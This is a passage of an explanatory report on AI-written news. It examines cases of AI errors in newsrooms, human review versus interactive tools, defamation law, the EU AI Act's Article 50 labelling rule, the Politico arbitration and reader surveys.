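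A *New York Times* editor faced a similar problem with a book review published in January 2026. The freelance reviewer had used an AI tool on his draft and failed to notice that it had inserted material from *The Guardian*'s review of the same novel. An editor could have checked every statement against the novel and found nothing wrong, because the problem was copied wording. After a reader recognised the similarities, the *Times* added a note to the review and stopped working with the freelancer. Plagiarism software might have caught the copied language, but more thorough rewording would have been harder to detect.

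Whoever approved the text in these cases could have found the errors but had no particular reason to look. A simple remedy would be for reporters to mark every quotation or passage that came through an AI tool and attach the original source, so that the editor knows which sentences to check first. This would work only if the reporter knows where the words came from and admits it, which King Features' freelancer did not.

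Sometimes the editor never sees the final text. Apple's iPhone software used to summarise news organisations' push notifications, and some of the summaries were wrong. Apple pulled the feature in January 2025, according to KVIA, a Texas broadcaster. An editor might have approved every word of the original notification, but Apple's software rewrote it after it left the newsroom, so only Apple could have checked the summary before readers saw it.

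### Errors that never make a list

AI errors in news are certainly embarrassing, but a list of failures cannot show that they are also rare, as KVIA's article describes them, because the list omits stories without errors. According to The Washington Times (2025), a search in March 2025 found at least 20 Bloomberg articles whose AI summaries the company had removed after publication. Those 20 would be 0.2% of the total if Bloomberg had published 10,000 summaries by then, but 5% if it had published 400. Tani gives a rough total for Business Insider, which had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories under human editors and made a minor correction to one, but that is too few stories to estimate an error rate.

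Lists also miss the errors that nobody notices. A reader found the error in the Poilievre quotation by looking through the politician's speeches. If the reporter had attributed the quotation to an unnamed official, readers would have had nothing to look up. Cyca asks what happens to misrepresented sources who don't want to challenge a powerful newspaper. Maier's survey found that most sources don't complain even about ordinary errors.

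Systematic checks can find far more errors than complaints do. A Dutch journalist checked 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and chief executive of Mediahuis Ireland, and found quotations he couldn't verify in 15 of them. Vandermeersch admitted that he had relied on AI summaries. He had noticed false quotations in two articles months earlier and corrected neither. Ars Technica, by contrast, found no further problems when it reviewed its recent work after the Shambaugh story, though it did not say how many articles it had examined.

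Famous publications have more readers looking for mistakes, and journalists elsewhere are keener to report their errors. None of the eight main cases comes from a small local paper, although Russell and colleagues found AI text far more often at small US newspapers than at large ones. False quotations are probably over-represented too, because the person quoted can deny them. A story that leaves out an important fact is much less likely to lead to a public correction, so lists like this contain little about bias.

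### How many had a human in the loop

Five of the eight cases had a human in the loop: the Times quotation, Ars Technica, CNET, the Sacramento Bee and, if it followed its own code, the Daily Beast. VGX and the Washington Post's podcasts had nobody reading each item before publication. The Sun-Times is harder to classify because a freelancer submitted the reading list and King Features passed it on, but nobody at the newspaper reviewed it. Counting those earlier steps would bring the total to six.

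This is enough to reject the claim that adding a person makes AI text safe to publish. It does not show that adding one is useless, because that depends on how much AI text people approve in the first place. Suppose the eight cases were a fair sample, which they are not, and that people approve 90% of AI-assisted stories. The approved stories would then account for five-eighths of the errors but nine-tenths of the output, and would go wrong about a fifth as often as the unread ones:

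(5/8 ÷ 0.9) ÷ (3/8 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.19

If people approved only half of the stories, the same count would imply that approved stories went wrong about 1.7 times as often. Nobody has published the actual share, so it is unclear which conclusion is correct.

An editor could have caught the wrong king and the mixed languages in VGX's stories by reading them once. Catching the false quotations at the Times and Ars Technica required checking the speech or the blog, and catching the errors at the Bee required comparing the draft with the reporters' notes. An editor who only reads the draft can therefore make AI text look much better while leaving in the errors that do the most harm to the people in the story.

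## Tools that keep the journalist involved throughout

The argument for interactive design is that editors know more about a story when they have helped make it. An editor who receives a finished draft about the swimming pool has to work out which documents the tool read, which it ignored, and why the story leads with the money instead of the divided vote. If she had picked the documents and the angle herself, she would already know that the savings figure is an official's estimate and that the article naming Ruth Marlow as leader dates from 2023.

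The argument depends on journalists reading the material they choose from, using what they learned when they check the draft, and making their own choices rather than just accepting the tool's first suggestions. None of this is certain, since a journalist can tick five documents without opening any of them.

### Choosing the documents

While gathering sources, a journalist can keep outdated or unreliable ones out of a story. Once she has noticed an old article's date, she can discard it in seconds, which prevents the tool from copying its errors. Finding the right documents takes much longer, so software can also save the most time at this stage.

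iTromsø, a local newspaper in northern Norway with an editorial staff of 25, built a tool that finds documents and leaves the reporting to people. As Henriksson (2025) reports in *A small Norwegian newsroom punches above its weight*, its journalists were spending two to three hours at a time in the municipal archives, and a larger local rival was beating them to stories. Working with IBM, the paper developed DJINN, which extracts documents from the archives, summarises them and ranks them by newsworthiness. Journalists helped design the scoring system. A reporter looks through the results, then rings sources and writes the story.

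Lars Adrian Giske, the paper's head of AI, said that searches that took two hours now take five minutes, and that DJINN helped produce six cover stories in one week. The paper's owner, Polaris Media, had introduced DJINN in 35 newsrooms by February 2024. Most of those newsrooms have since published more about urban development.

These figures come from the person in charge of the project, and they measure speed and output, not accuracy. A mistake in a DJINN summary probably does little harm if the reporter opens the document and calls people before writing. A mistake in the ranking is harder to notice. If DJINN ranks 200 documents and the reporter opens only the top ten, she won't know if the best story was number 140. A newsroom could estimate how often this happens by having someone read a random sample of low-ranked documents each month.

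Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025), in *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, describe a similar tool for following the war in Ukraine. They first interviewed 12 journalists, who said they were overwhelmed by posts on the messaging service Telegram. The journalists wanted automatic filtering and summaries, but only with links to the original posts. Every morning, the resulting system, TeleFlash, collected the previous day's posts from more than 170 channels, selected those containing certain keywords, and used an OpenAI model to summarise them in English and Finnish. Each point in the summary linked to its source.

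The researchers invited more than thirty journalists to try TeleFlash. Eleven joined, and the researchers could see that they were reading the reports, but they gave almost no feedback. Some weren't familiar with Slack, the workplace chat service that delivered the reports. Nobody measured accuracy, but the researchers noticed one error, in which a report treated a person mentioned in two posts as two different people. They also couldn't see how the model decided which posts were newsworthy. A journalist can use the links to check a summary, but not to find what it left out.

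*Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025) found that when AI systems chose evidence more as human journalists do, their stories did not necessarily improve. It also points out that a new angle can require new sources halfway through the work, so a useful tool has to let the journalist go back and choose evidence again.

### Choosing the angle

A journalist who chooses the angle can prevent bias that a fact-check rarely detects, such as a rent story that leads with the developers and never mentions the exemption for new buildings. Choosing the angle takes a few minutes, or longer if she changes her mind after seeing a draft.

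Software can suggest angles, but so far its suggestions seem limited. Dutch journalists interviewed for *On Controlled Change* used AI to explore angles and found its ideas often lacked specificity and depth. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) compared stories an AI system wrote from datasets with journalists' published stories. The system covered and analyzed the data better, but it recovered only about half of the journalists' angles, because the rest came from reporting it couldn't do. In a story about repair cafés, for example, it missed the reporter's angle that manufacturers were responsible for making products that independent mechanics can't diagnose.

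*Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023) compared several designs directly, though only for headlines. Forty freelancers with experience in journalism, editing or writing each wrote headlines for 20 news articles. One group worked without AI, and the other three used GPT-3.5. Of these three, one chose from three suggested headlines, another picked keywords to emphasise before choosing, and the third did the same and then edited the result. Twenty evaluators ranked these headlines alongside the published ones and some that the model had written alone. They considered taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth.

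| How the headline was written | Average rank (1 = best, 6 = worst) |
|---|---|
| Published original | 3.2 |
| Model alone | 3.2 |
| Person picks keywords, then a headline | 3.4 |
| Person picks keywords, then a headline, then edits it | 3.4 |
| Person picks a headline | 3.7 |
| Person writes by hand | 3.8 |

Picking keywords first, a simple way to choose an angle, led to better headlines than only choosing a headline at the end. Editing took extra time and did not improve the ranking. This supports involving people early rather than late, but the model did at least as well with nobody involved. The comparison with the model alone rests on just 20 headlines, one per article, and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. The evaluators also gave each headline a single overall rank, which could be low because the headline was dull or because it was inaccurate, so the results don't show how many headlines were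 false.

### Approving an outline

A journalist can read an outline more quickly than a draft and see at a glance if an important fact is missing. ReelFramer, the tool the journalism students used to make TikTok videos, includes an outlining step. The user picks a style, such as an expert explaining the news to a newcomer. GPT-4 then proposes a "premise" with characters, a setting, a plot and the main facts to include. The user can accept, edit or regenerate the premise before the model writes the script.

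In *ReelFramer*, Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether this step helps. They generated 24 scripts from six Associated Press articles, half of them from premises that one of the researchers had approved. She left nine of the twelve premises unchanged. Experts with a background in journalism then rated the scripts out of 7. Scripts with a premise scored higher for covering the important information (5.50 against 4.63) and for coherence (5.92 against 4.63). They were also rated slightly more accurate (6.83 against 6.67), but that difference could be due to chance.

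This is unsurprising, because the outline sets out what the script should include but doesn't help the model copy it correctly. The scripts were also already so accurate that they had little room to improve. An outline therefore helps prevent omissions well, but it probably does little to prevent invented facts.

In a separate user study, five journalism students each made two videos with ReelFramer, taking 12.8 minutes on average to settle on a script. Three experienced journalists gave the finished videos an average of 5.33 out of 7 for accuracy. That is lower than the scores for the scripts, but different people rated the scripts, which were based on different articles. The journalists blamed most of the inaccuracies on the students' artistic choices. One student, for instance, played an oil company as a person drilling in Alaska, although the company had not started drilling. The study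 shows that people can add errors of their own when they have more to do, but nobody made videos without ReelFramer for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the tool made the students more or less accurate.

### Checking claims beside their sources

If the tool displays each claim next to the passage that supports it, the journalist can catch invented facts and contradictions without searching for the evidence. She can also catch attribution drift if the passage includes the speaker's name. At 20 seconds per claim, checking a story with 30 claims takes ten minutes.

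Journalists seem to want tools that link their output to its sources. Two students in the ReelFramer study kept switching between the tool and the original article to check details, and suggested linking the two. The TV2 intern who made an election quiz told Reisjå and Løvlie that she preferred NotebookLM to the broadcaster's own tool because it gave clear references to the party programmes. NotebookLM also had the lowest error rate in the TikTok study, though that could have been chance.

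*Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that a cited paragraph or sentence can contain a lot of irrelevant text, which slows the reader down, and proposes citing only the necessary part of a sentence. That would save time, but a careless cut could remove an attribution such as "Cllr Reid said" from the citation and make an unattributed claim look fully supported.

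Highlighting can also make people too trusting. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts behind its answers to arithmetic and reading questions. People checked the highlighted answers nearly 25% faster, but when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make them believe it was right. A newsroom tool should therefore show enough of the source for an editor to disagree with the tool. Newsrooms should also test it on drafts with planted errors as well as correct ones.

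### Who writes first

Final approval is the last chance to stop any kind of error, but how much an editor can catch then depends on what she learned beforehand. Two Norwegian tools put the reporter's work at opposite ends of the process.

Dagbladet uses a tool that its AI manager calls a "quotation story machine" to draft simple stories based mainly on other outlets' reporting. A reporter enters an article, for example from the *Daily Mail*, gets a draft within seconds, then corrects and publishes it. The manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that the drafts are usually very good, that they have often become the most-read stories of the day, and that some reporters have written three in an evening alongside more important work. Reporters have clear instructions to know the story they enter and to review the draft carefully.

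At Dagbladet, the reporter chooses the source article, but the tool does everything else before she sees a draft. Checking the draft against that one article need not take long. Reporters at Bergens Tidende check AI summaries in a couple of minutes at most, but they are summarising their own stories. Dagbladet's reporter has only read another outlet's story, so if the *Daily Mail* got a fact wrong, she could compare the two texts perfectly and still publish the error. Dagbladet gave no error rate for these stories, and its manager said that the newsroom had to accept some mistakes while it experimented.

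Journalists can use an ordinary chatbot in much the same way, but a tool that lets them make choices doesn't ensure that they will. *Developing Story* (2024) examined chatbot conversations that it traced to two news agencies. In some, the user developed an article over several exchanges, while in others a single request produced the whole text. One user asked for a new article based on another outlet's, adding "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them". Another request produced a headline that the user published unedited.

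VG's reporters use Buddy Reader after they have written a draft. They paste in the text and select a "buddy" for a particular job, such as finding repetition, correcting grammar, improving the headline or marking words that readers may not understand. The suggestions come with explanations, and the reporter decides which to use. VG reports that around half of the newsroom uses the tool in a typical week, making about 400 queries in total.

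A reporter who gathered the facts and wrote the text is well placed to notice a suggestion that changes the meaning. She is less able to spot errors when a buddy adds material she didn't have, such as a fact box or an explanation of a technical term. VG says journalists must check such explanations, but it gives no figures on accuracy. VG's account appears on a website run by OpenAI, which supplies the technology for many of VG's tools.

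Another way to start with the writer's own knowledge is to have the model ask the questions. *LLMs as Science Journalists* (2026) describes a prototype that interviews researchers about their papers before they write a summary for the public. Two-thirds of the participants agreed that this was more helpful for recalling details of the paper, though this was their opinion rather than the result of a memory test. A newsroom tool could question a reporter about a council meeting in the same way, and the answers would include information that isn't in any document.

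### The pool story both ways

Suppose the editor of a small newspaper is handling the pool story alone, and her only role is to approve the final draft. It begins: "The council, led by Ruth Marlow, has voted to close the swimming pool. The building is beyond repair, and closing it will save £310,000 a year." She may remember that Marlow has resigned, but she can't tell from the text that "beyond repair" is Cllr Reid's opinion and that the £310,000 is the finance officer's estimate. She also has no reason to think about the survey that Cllr Hale asked to see, because the draft doesn't mention it.

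With an interactive tool, she first sees a list of the minutes, the council's press release and the 2023 article about Marlow. She discards the old article, reads the minutes and notices Hale's request. The tool suggests leading with the savings, but she chooses the survey and rings the council, which tells her the survey won't be ready until spring. She adds this to the outline. The new draft still includes the unattributed claim that the building is beyond repair, but the passage beside it begins "Cllr Reid said", so she restores the attribution.

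| What the editor knows at sign-off | Final approval only | Interactive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents the tool used | Only if it lists them | Yes, because she chose them |
| Who leads the council | Only from memory | She has removed the outdated article but still needs a current source |
| Who said the building was beyond repair | No | Yes, from the passage beside the claim |
| What the draft leaves out | No | Some of it, because she read the minutes |
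| Whether the survey is finished | No | Yes, because she rang the council |

The model could still write Marlow's name from its training text. In that case the tool should find no passage to support the claim, and the editor would have a reason to look the claim up.

Gaining the extra knowledge takes time. Suppose she spends five minutes choosing and reading the documents, two on the angle, two on the outline, ten on checking 30 claims and three on a final read, for a total of 22 minutes, not counting the phone call. Reading only the finished draft would take three minutes, but checking every claim without help, at a minute each, would bring the total to 33. *Envisioning the Applications and Implications of Generative AI for News Media* (Nishal and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites a report that editing CNET's AI drafts took longer than editing a journalist's work.

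However, a newsroom can display source passages beside a finished draft. The editor would then need 13 minutes, ten to check the claims and three for the final read. Most of the time saved on checking therefore comes from the passages, not from her earlier involvement. That involvement takes another nine minutes and gives her a better idea of what is missing. The extra time seems worthwhile for a disputed closure, but not for a notice of the pool's holiday opening hours. A diligent editor could also learn much the same by reading the meeting minutes before opening a finished draft.

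In a larger newsroom, the reporter would use the tool and an editor would approve the story. The editor would know no more than before unless the tool also showed which documents the reporter had chosen and rejected, and which claims the reporter had changed.

### Taking part without learning the material

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) is the best test of whether people learn their sources while working with AI. In the study, 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. Each had seven documents, some more trustworthy than others, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot with access to the documents, either for the first third of the time, for the last third, or throughout.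 Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to sources, and lost points for fabrications. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory.

| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
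| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People given ten minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given thirty tended to do better if they began alone. The differences between individual groups in the 30-minute essays could be due to chance, but the reversal between the two time limits was too large for that. People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered fewer documents than those who never had it, and were worse at judging which sources to trust (34% correct against 44%).

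This is a serious problem for the argument for interactive design. A person can work with an AI tool from start to finish and still know less about the sources than someone who worked without it. One likely reason is that she reads the chatbot's summaries instead of the documents. However, the participants weren't journalists, and the chatbot didn't require them to select sources or approve an outline. Zhi and colleagues also didn't include a group that only received a finished essay to approve, and that group might have remembered even less.

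Early suggestions can also limit what people think of. Given thirty minutes instead of ten, participants who began alone came up with about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while those who had the chatbot from the start added almost none. People who got it only at the end wrote less one-sided essays than those without it, apparently because some added arguments for the other side. For a reporter with enough time, this favours tools like Buddy Reader, which comment on work she has already done. A reporter on a tight deadline may do better to start with AI. Reisjå and Løvlie report that journalists at VG had to run new ideas through an AI service before discussing them with a colleague, which risks giving everyone the same starting point.

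Journalists who make good choices while using a tool don't necessarily catch its errors, either. The students who used ReelFramer for 14 weeks made choices throughout but still performed faulty lines that their editor later caught. The TV2 intern also used AI throughout her work and still missed errors. Knowing the story may have mattered more than using an interactive tool. Wang and colleagues describe two occasions when students did without ReelFramer because they had reported the original story and could easily retell it. But one student who skipped the tool for three videos left out too much information every time, so its structure was useful too.

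In both newsrooms, a colleague noticed problems that the person using the tool had missed, so involving the reporter earlier is not a reason to remove the editor at the end.

### The comparison nobody has made

Most studies of interactive writing tools measure whether people like them. *CoWriter* (October 2026) describes a system that leads the writer through each stage of a document. People who used it felt more engaged and had a stronger sense of ownership, and human judges preferred their documents to those from an ordinary AI writing tool. The study wasn't about news, and a preferred document can still contain false statements.

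In a short workshop paper without a user study, Nishal and Diakopoulos proposed ways for journalists to work with AI on angles, summaries and edits. They asked how closely reporters would examine the AI's output and how they would balance limited time against the freedom to experiment. Later prototypes have partly answered the second question, but there still seems to be no study comparing published error rates when journalists only approve the final output with those when they work with the AI throughout.

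A newsroom group could run an experiment that randomly assigns stories to either final approval or the interactive tool. Journalists would get the same documents and the same total time under both designs, and someone else would count the errors, including omissions and missing attributions. Equal time is essential, because otherwise the interactive tool might produce fewer errors only because journalists spent longer on each story. If 20% of stories contained an error under final approval and 10% with the interactive tool, the experiment would need about 200 stories in each group to detect the difference reliably. With each of the 35 newsrooms that use DJINN contributing one story a week, that would take about three months.

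## Legal responsibility, newsroom rules and readers' trust

One argument for keeping people in news production is accountability, which would matter even if AI made no more mistakes than editors do. When a story harms somebody, someone has to explain where the claim came from, correct it and, if necessary, defend it in court. A model has no money to pay damages. When asked why it wrote a sentence, it generates a plausible reason that may be unrelated to how it produced the sentence.

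The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a person must read every story. If the pool story wrongly accused a contractor of faking the survey, he could demand a correction and sue the newspaper whether or not anyone there had read it. For this he needs a publisher that he can contact and that can pay damages.

Having a person handle the story matters more when the newspaper has to explain how it came to publish the accusation. A reporter can use her notes to show that Cllr Reid made it at the meeting. If nobody handled the story, the newspaper needs records to work out which documents the tool retrieved and what instructions it had. Good logs would solve much of this problem, but they can't show that anyone had a reason to believe the accusation, which can matter in court.

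### Suing over a story nobody read

In England, a person suing a newspaper for defamation has to show that it published a statement about her that seriously harmed her reputation or was likely to. She doesn't have to prove that the newspaper was careless. The newspaper then needs a defence, such as truth. The Defamation Act 1996 protects some people who pass on a statement after taking reasonable care, but not the statement's author, editor or commercial publisher. A newspaper therefore can't escape liability by showing that software wrote the story and nobody read it.

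Human review can still help the newspaper after it publishes an error. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the newspaper has a defence if the statement was on a matter of public interest and the newspaper reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. If nobody at the newspaper read the story before publication, it is hard to see who could have held that belief.

In the United States, automation might protect a publisher from some libel claims. Since the Supreme Court decided *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials, and later other public figures, have had to prove that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A publisher could argue that nobody knew a story was false because nobody read it before publication. A politician could reply that it was reckless to keep using a tool known to invent quotations, and could cite internal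 tests like the Washington Post's, in which most podcast scripts failed. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence, which should be easier if nobody at the newspaper read the accusation before publishing it.

In the best-known US case, the radio host Mark Walters sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, after the chatbot falsely told the editor of a gun-news site that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled in favour of OpenAI, partly because it had warned users about errors and partly because the editor had not believed the claim. If the editor had published it, Walters would probably have had a stronger case against the site, since readers expect a news story to be true, while a chatbot's users are told not to assume that its answers are accurate.

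The threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make publishers check automated stories. If a publisher ran 10,000 of them a year and each check cost £3, checking them all would cost £30,000. If the checks prevented one £50,000 libel claim every two years, they would save an average of £25,000 a year, so a publisher that cared only about money would not do them. Many harmful errors also don't defame anyone. A reader who misses a benefit payment because a newspaper printed the wrong deadline will rarely be able to sue.

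Press councils can deal with such errors. In Britain, the code enforced by the press regulator IPSO requires newspapers to take care over accuracy and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly, and it does not exempt machine-written text. Under the German Press Council's code, publishers are responsible for everything they publish as journalism, including AI-generated content. But press councils mostly act on complaints, and they can usually only demand a correction or issue a reprimand. They also depend on publishers signing up, which AI content farms have little reason to do.

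### Blame without control

A newspaper could satisfy the demand for accountability by putting an editor's name on all its AI stories without giving her the means to check them. *FAccT-Checked*, a review of AI in journalism, helps explain what is wrong with this. It divides editorial authority into decision rights (who chooses what to publish), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge people accept) and responsibility (who can be held to account). Normally the same person has all three. For example, an editor who decides to lead with a divided council vote knows why she did so and handles the complaints.

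AI can separate responsibility for editorial choices from control over them. The review describes an internal shift, in which journalists gradually defer to a model without anyone deciding they should, and an external one, in which decisions move to the technology companies that supply the tools. In either case, the newspaper remains responsible for choices it no longer really makes. A supplier might update its model overnight and change how every council story portrays landlords.

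The review bases this framework on 209 publications and other records, and its researchers acknowledge that another team might have organised the material differently. The framework is useful for describing the problem, but it can't show how often newsrooms lose control in this way.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. An editor who has to approve a story every thirty seconds fits the description, because her name is on the approval even though the managers who set her workload have in effect decided that nobody will check the facts.

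The Ars Technica reporter who was punished for an AI error could easily have checked his quotations, but a hurried editor may lack the time to check a story even if she has the power to reject it. The Washington Post's podcast testers had time to find errors but no power to stop the launch. A newsroom can fairly hold an editor responsible only if it gives her the power to reject a story, the time to check it and access to the sources.

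### The EU's labelling rule

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, organisations must clearly label text generated or manipulated by AI if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label it if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it.

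A newspaper may therefore publish AI text that nobody has read, as long as it labels the text. The rule doesn't require the text to be accurate.

"Public interest" covers most of what newspapers publish, including politics, public services, crime, health and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. One of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision, published on a newspaper's website. The pool story would need a label under the same conditions.

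The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. Journalists who work under a newspaper's instructions are not separate deployers, so the company would pay any fine. This is sensible because the company also decides how much time its editors have. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Small companies face the lower of the two limits, so a local paper with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

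In July 2026, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) set out how it interprets the exception. Human review means a "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief actually exercises the power to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance, including whether the sources are trustworthy.

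According to the European Commission, publishers cannot qualify for the exception through spelling checks, automated review, quick approval without engaging with the content, or an editorial policy that is not applied in practice. The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off the text. Publishers should make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them, for example in a website's legal information or a newspaper's masthead.

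The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. When it approved the text on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) said the guidelines would apply only once it formally adopted them in all the EU's languages. The labelling duty did not depend on their adoption.

Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission released the final version on 10 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026). Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while publishers that don't sign may get more requests for information. The code includes practical advice on labels and an optional Commission icon.

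### Three workflows under the rule

If the newspaper covering the pool vote were in the EU and used AI to write a short version of each council story, whether those versions needed a label would depend on what people did before publication.

| Workflow | What people do before publication | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier model checks the summary, software publishes it, and an editor monitors the site | Nothing | Yes |
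| An editor approves a summary every thirty seconds | Look for typing errors and odd phrases | Yes |
| The reporter checks the summary against her story and notes, and an editor can reject it | Check the facts | No, unless AI changes it afterwards |

The automated workflow needs a label however good the verifier is. A verifier that caught more errors than the reporter would make the summaries more accurate, but its checks wouldn't count as human review. The editor's monitoring doesn't count either when a summary is published, because she hasn't read it yet. If she later checked the facts and took responsibility for the summary, the newspaper could presumably remove the label.

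The thirty-second approval closely resembles one of the Commission's examples, in which a second AI system reviews and edits articles and a person then makes a superficial grammar check. The point at which checking stops being superficial is less clear, because the Commission sets no minimum time or number of claims to check. A reporter might, like those at Dagbladet, use AI to rewrite another newspaper's article, and then carefully compare the result with the original. She might qualify without checking the original's facts if she had good reason to trust that newspaper, since assessing sources is part of editorial control.

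The reporter who checks a summary of her own story clearly meets the test. Her newspaper can still lose the exception if its software later changes the approved summary, such as by shortening it for an app, translating it or adding a new figure. Each change would need another human check or a label. This could be the most demanding part of the guidelines for a newsroom that automatically produces many versions of each story. It is also a good rule, because editors can't vouch for text they haven't seen.

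News organisations can rely on their existing editorial processes to claim the exception, but only if they follow them. In 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken admitted that it had not properly done the human check its procedures required for a fact box. If Politiken published such a text now, the text would probably need a label.

The European duty to label AI text falls on deployers, and a company that only passes on AI content made by others, without any authority over how they used AI, is not a deployer. If the Chicago Sun-Times had been a European newspaper, it might not have had to label the invented reading list, because a freelancer had used the AI and the newspaper only printed the supplement. The duty might also not have applied because a list of summer novels may not count as a matter of public interest. Defamation law is stricter, since a newspaper that prints a libel from a supplier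 is usually still its publisher.

A bigger problem is that nobody can tell from the text whether an editor checked it. A newspaper worried about losing readers has a reason to claim the exception and leave off the label. If the regulator had a reason to ask, it could request evidence, such as a record of which claims an editor compared with which source.

### Newsroom rules and union contracts

Almost all the newsroom guidelines in the 17-country study required human supervision, but a general duty to supervise lacks detail. The AP was more specific in 2023, when it told staff to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material. Under this rule, a reporter should check a quotation supplied by a chatbot before using it, as she would one from an anonymous stranger. The AP's rule and Ars Technica's new ban on using AI for attributed material are easier to follow than an instruction to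 "review the text", because they set out what a reporter should do with a particular sentence.

A newspaper's management writes its guidelines and decides whether to enforce them, but a union contract can let staff challenge management before an outsider. In the United States, the union representing journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News brought such a challenge over two AI tools. Their contract, ratified in 2024, required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI that materially affected people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

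One of the tools wrote live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. The other, Report-Builder, produced 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to Politico's journalism. The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico's use of both tools had broken the contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an announcement by the journalists' union. He found that Politico had published the summaries on its home page without human editing and had left factual errors in them uncorrected. The reports had no editorial review and contained "glaring errors".

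The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". But the company would have broken the contract even if the tools had been accurate, because it had not given notice or bargained. After months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back the summaries, the union announced (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*, 2026).

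These accounts come from the winning side, and the press report *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) also attributes the findings to the union. The ruling interprets one contract, so it doesn't require other US publishers to have editors read AI text. Most journalists could not bring such a case, because only about one in six at US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review. Another 41% said they would join one if they could.

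The contract covered reports that software writes for a single subscriber, but the EU's rule might not. The Commission does not treat a chatbot's news summary as published if only the user who asked for it can see it. A report for one subscriber would probably fall outside Article 50(4) for the same reason, even if it carried a newspaper's name and cited its journalists.

### What readers prefer

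Most people are uncomfortable with news made by AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. YouGov questioned about 2,000 people online in each country between 14 August and 28 September, according to a set of research notes on the report, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). YouGov used quotas for age, gender, region, education and politics rather than a random sample, so the researchers treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningless.

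On average, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with AI-made news that had some human oversight, and 67% with news made by people. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that the preference for human involvement appeared in every country and that discomfort was especially high over commentary and opinion. Coats (2026) reports in *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* that the 12% figure has not changed since 2024, although far more people now use AI themselves.

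These figures suggest that an editor's final check does little for readers' trust, though publishers sometimes present it as the way to keep that trust. Adding human oversight to AI-made news raised comfort by only seven points, leaving it 48 points below comfort with human-made news. Readers may doubt that the oversight is thorough, which would be reasonable given how some newsrooms check. They seem to care more about who does most of the work. In the Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, 43% were comfortable with news made mostly by a person with some help from AI. That result favors tools that support a reporter over tools that give an editor a finished draft.

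People's stated preference for human-made news is not evidence about accuracy, because they had not compared human-made and automated stories and counted the errors. Many readers might still dislike the idea of automated election reports even if a template produced them without a single error.

People can also trust AI more than its record justifies. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers. That is high given the problems the EBU and BBC found in chatbots' news answers a year earlier, though the products have changed since and people who distrust chatbots are less likely to use them for news. Yet only 21% of users said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64% cited faster or easier answers.

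Readers' preferences still matter to a newsroom, which depends on their trust and often on their money. Newsrooms also have a reason to be open about how even an accurate story was made, since many readers would object if they knew. According to the research notes, respondents expected AI to make news cheaper to produce but less transparent and less trustworthy. They were pessimistic about the news media's use of AI largely because they believed the media would be dishonest about it.

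In a survey of nine countries, an average of 24% of respondents had seen a label on content made with AI in the previous week. That content could include images or social media posts as well as news. It is too early to tell from this whether Article 50(4) has made labels more common, because the survey began twelve days after the rule took effect and only three of the countries are in the EU.
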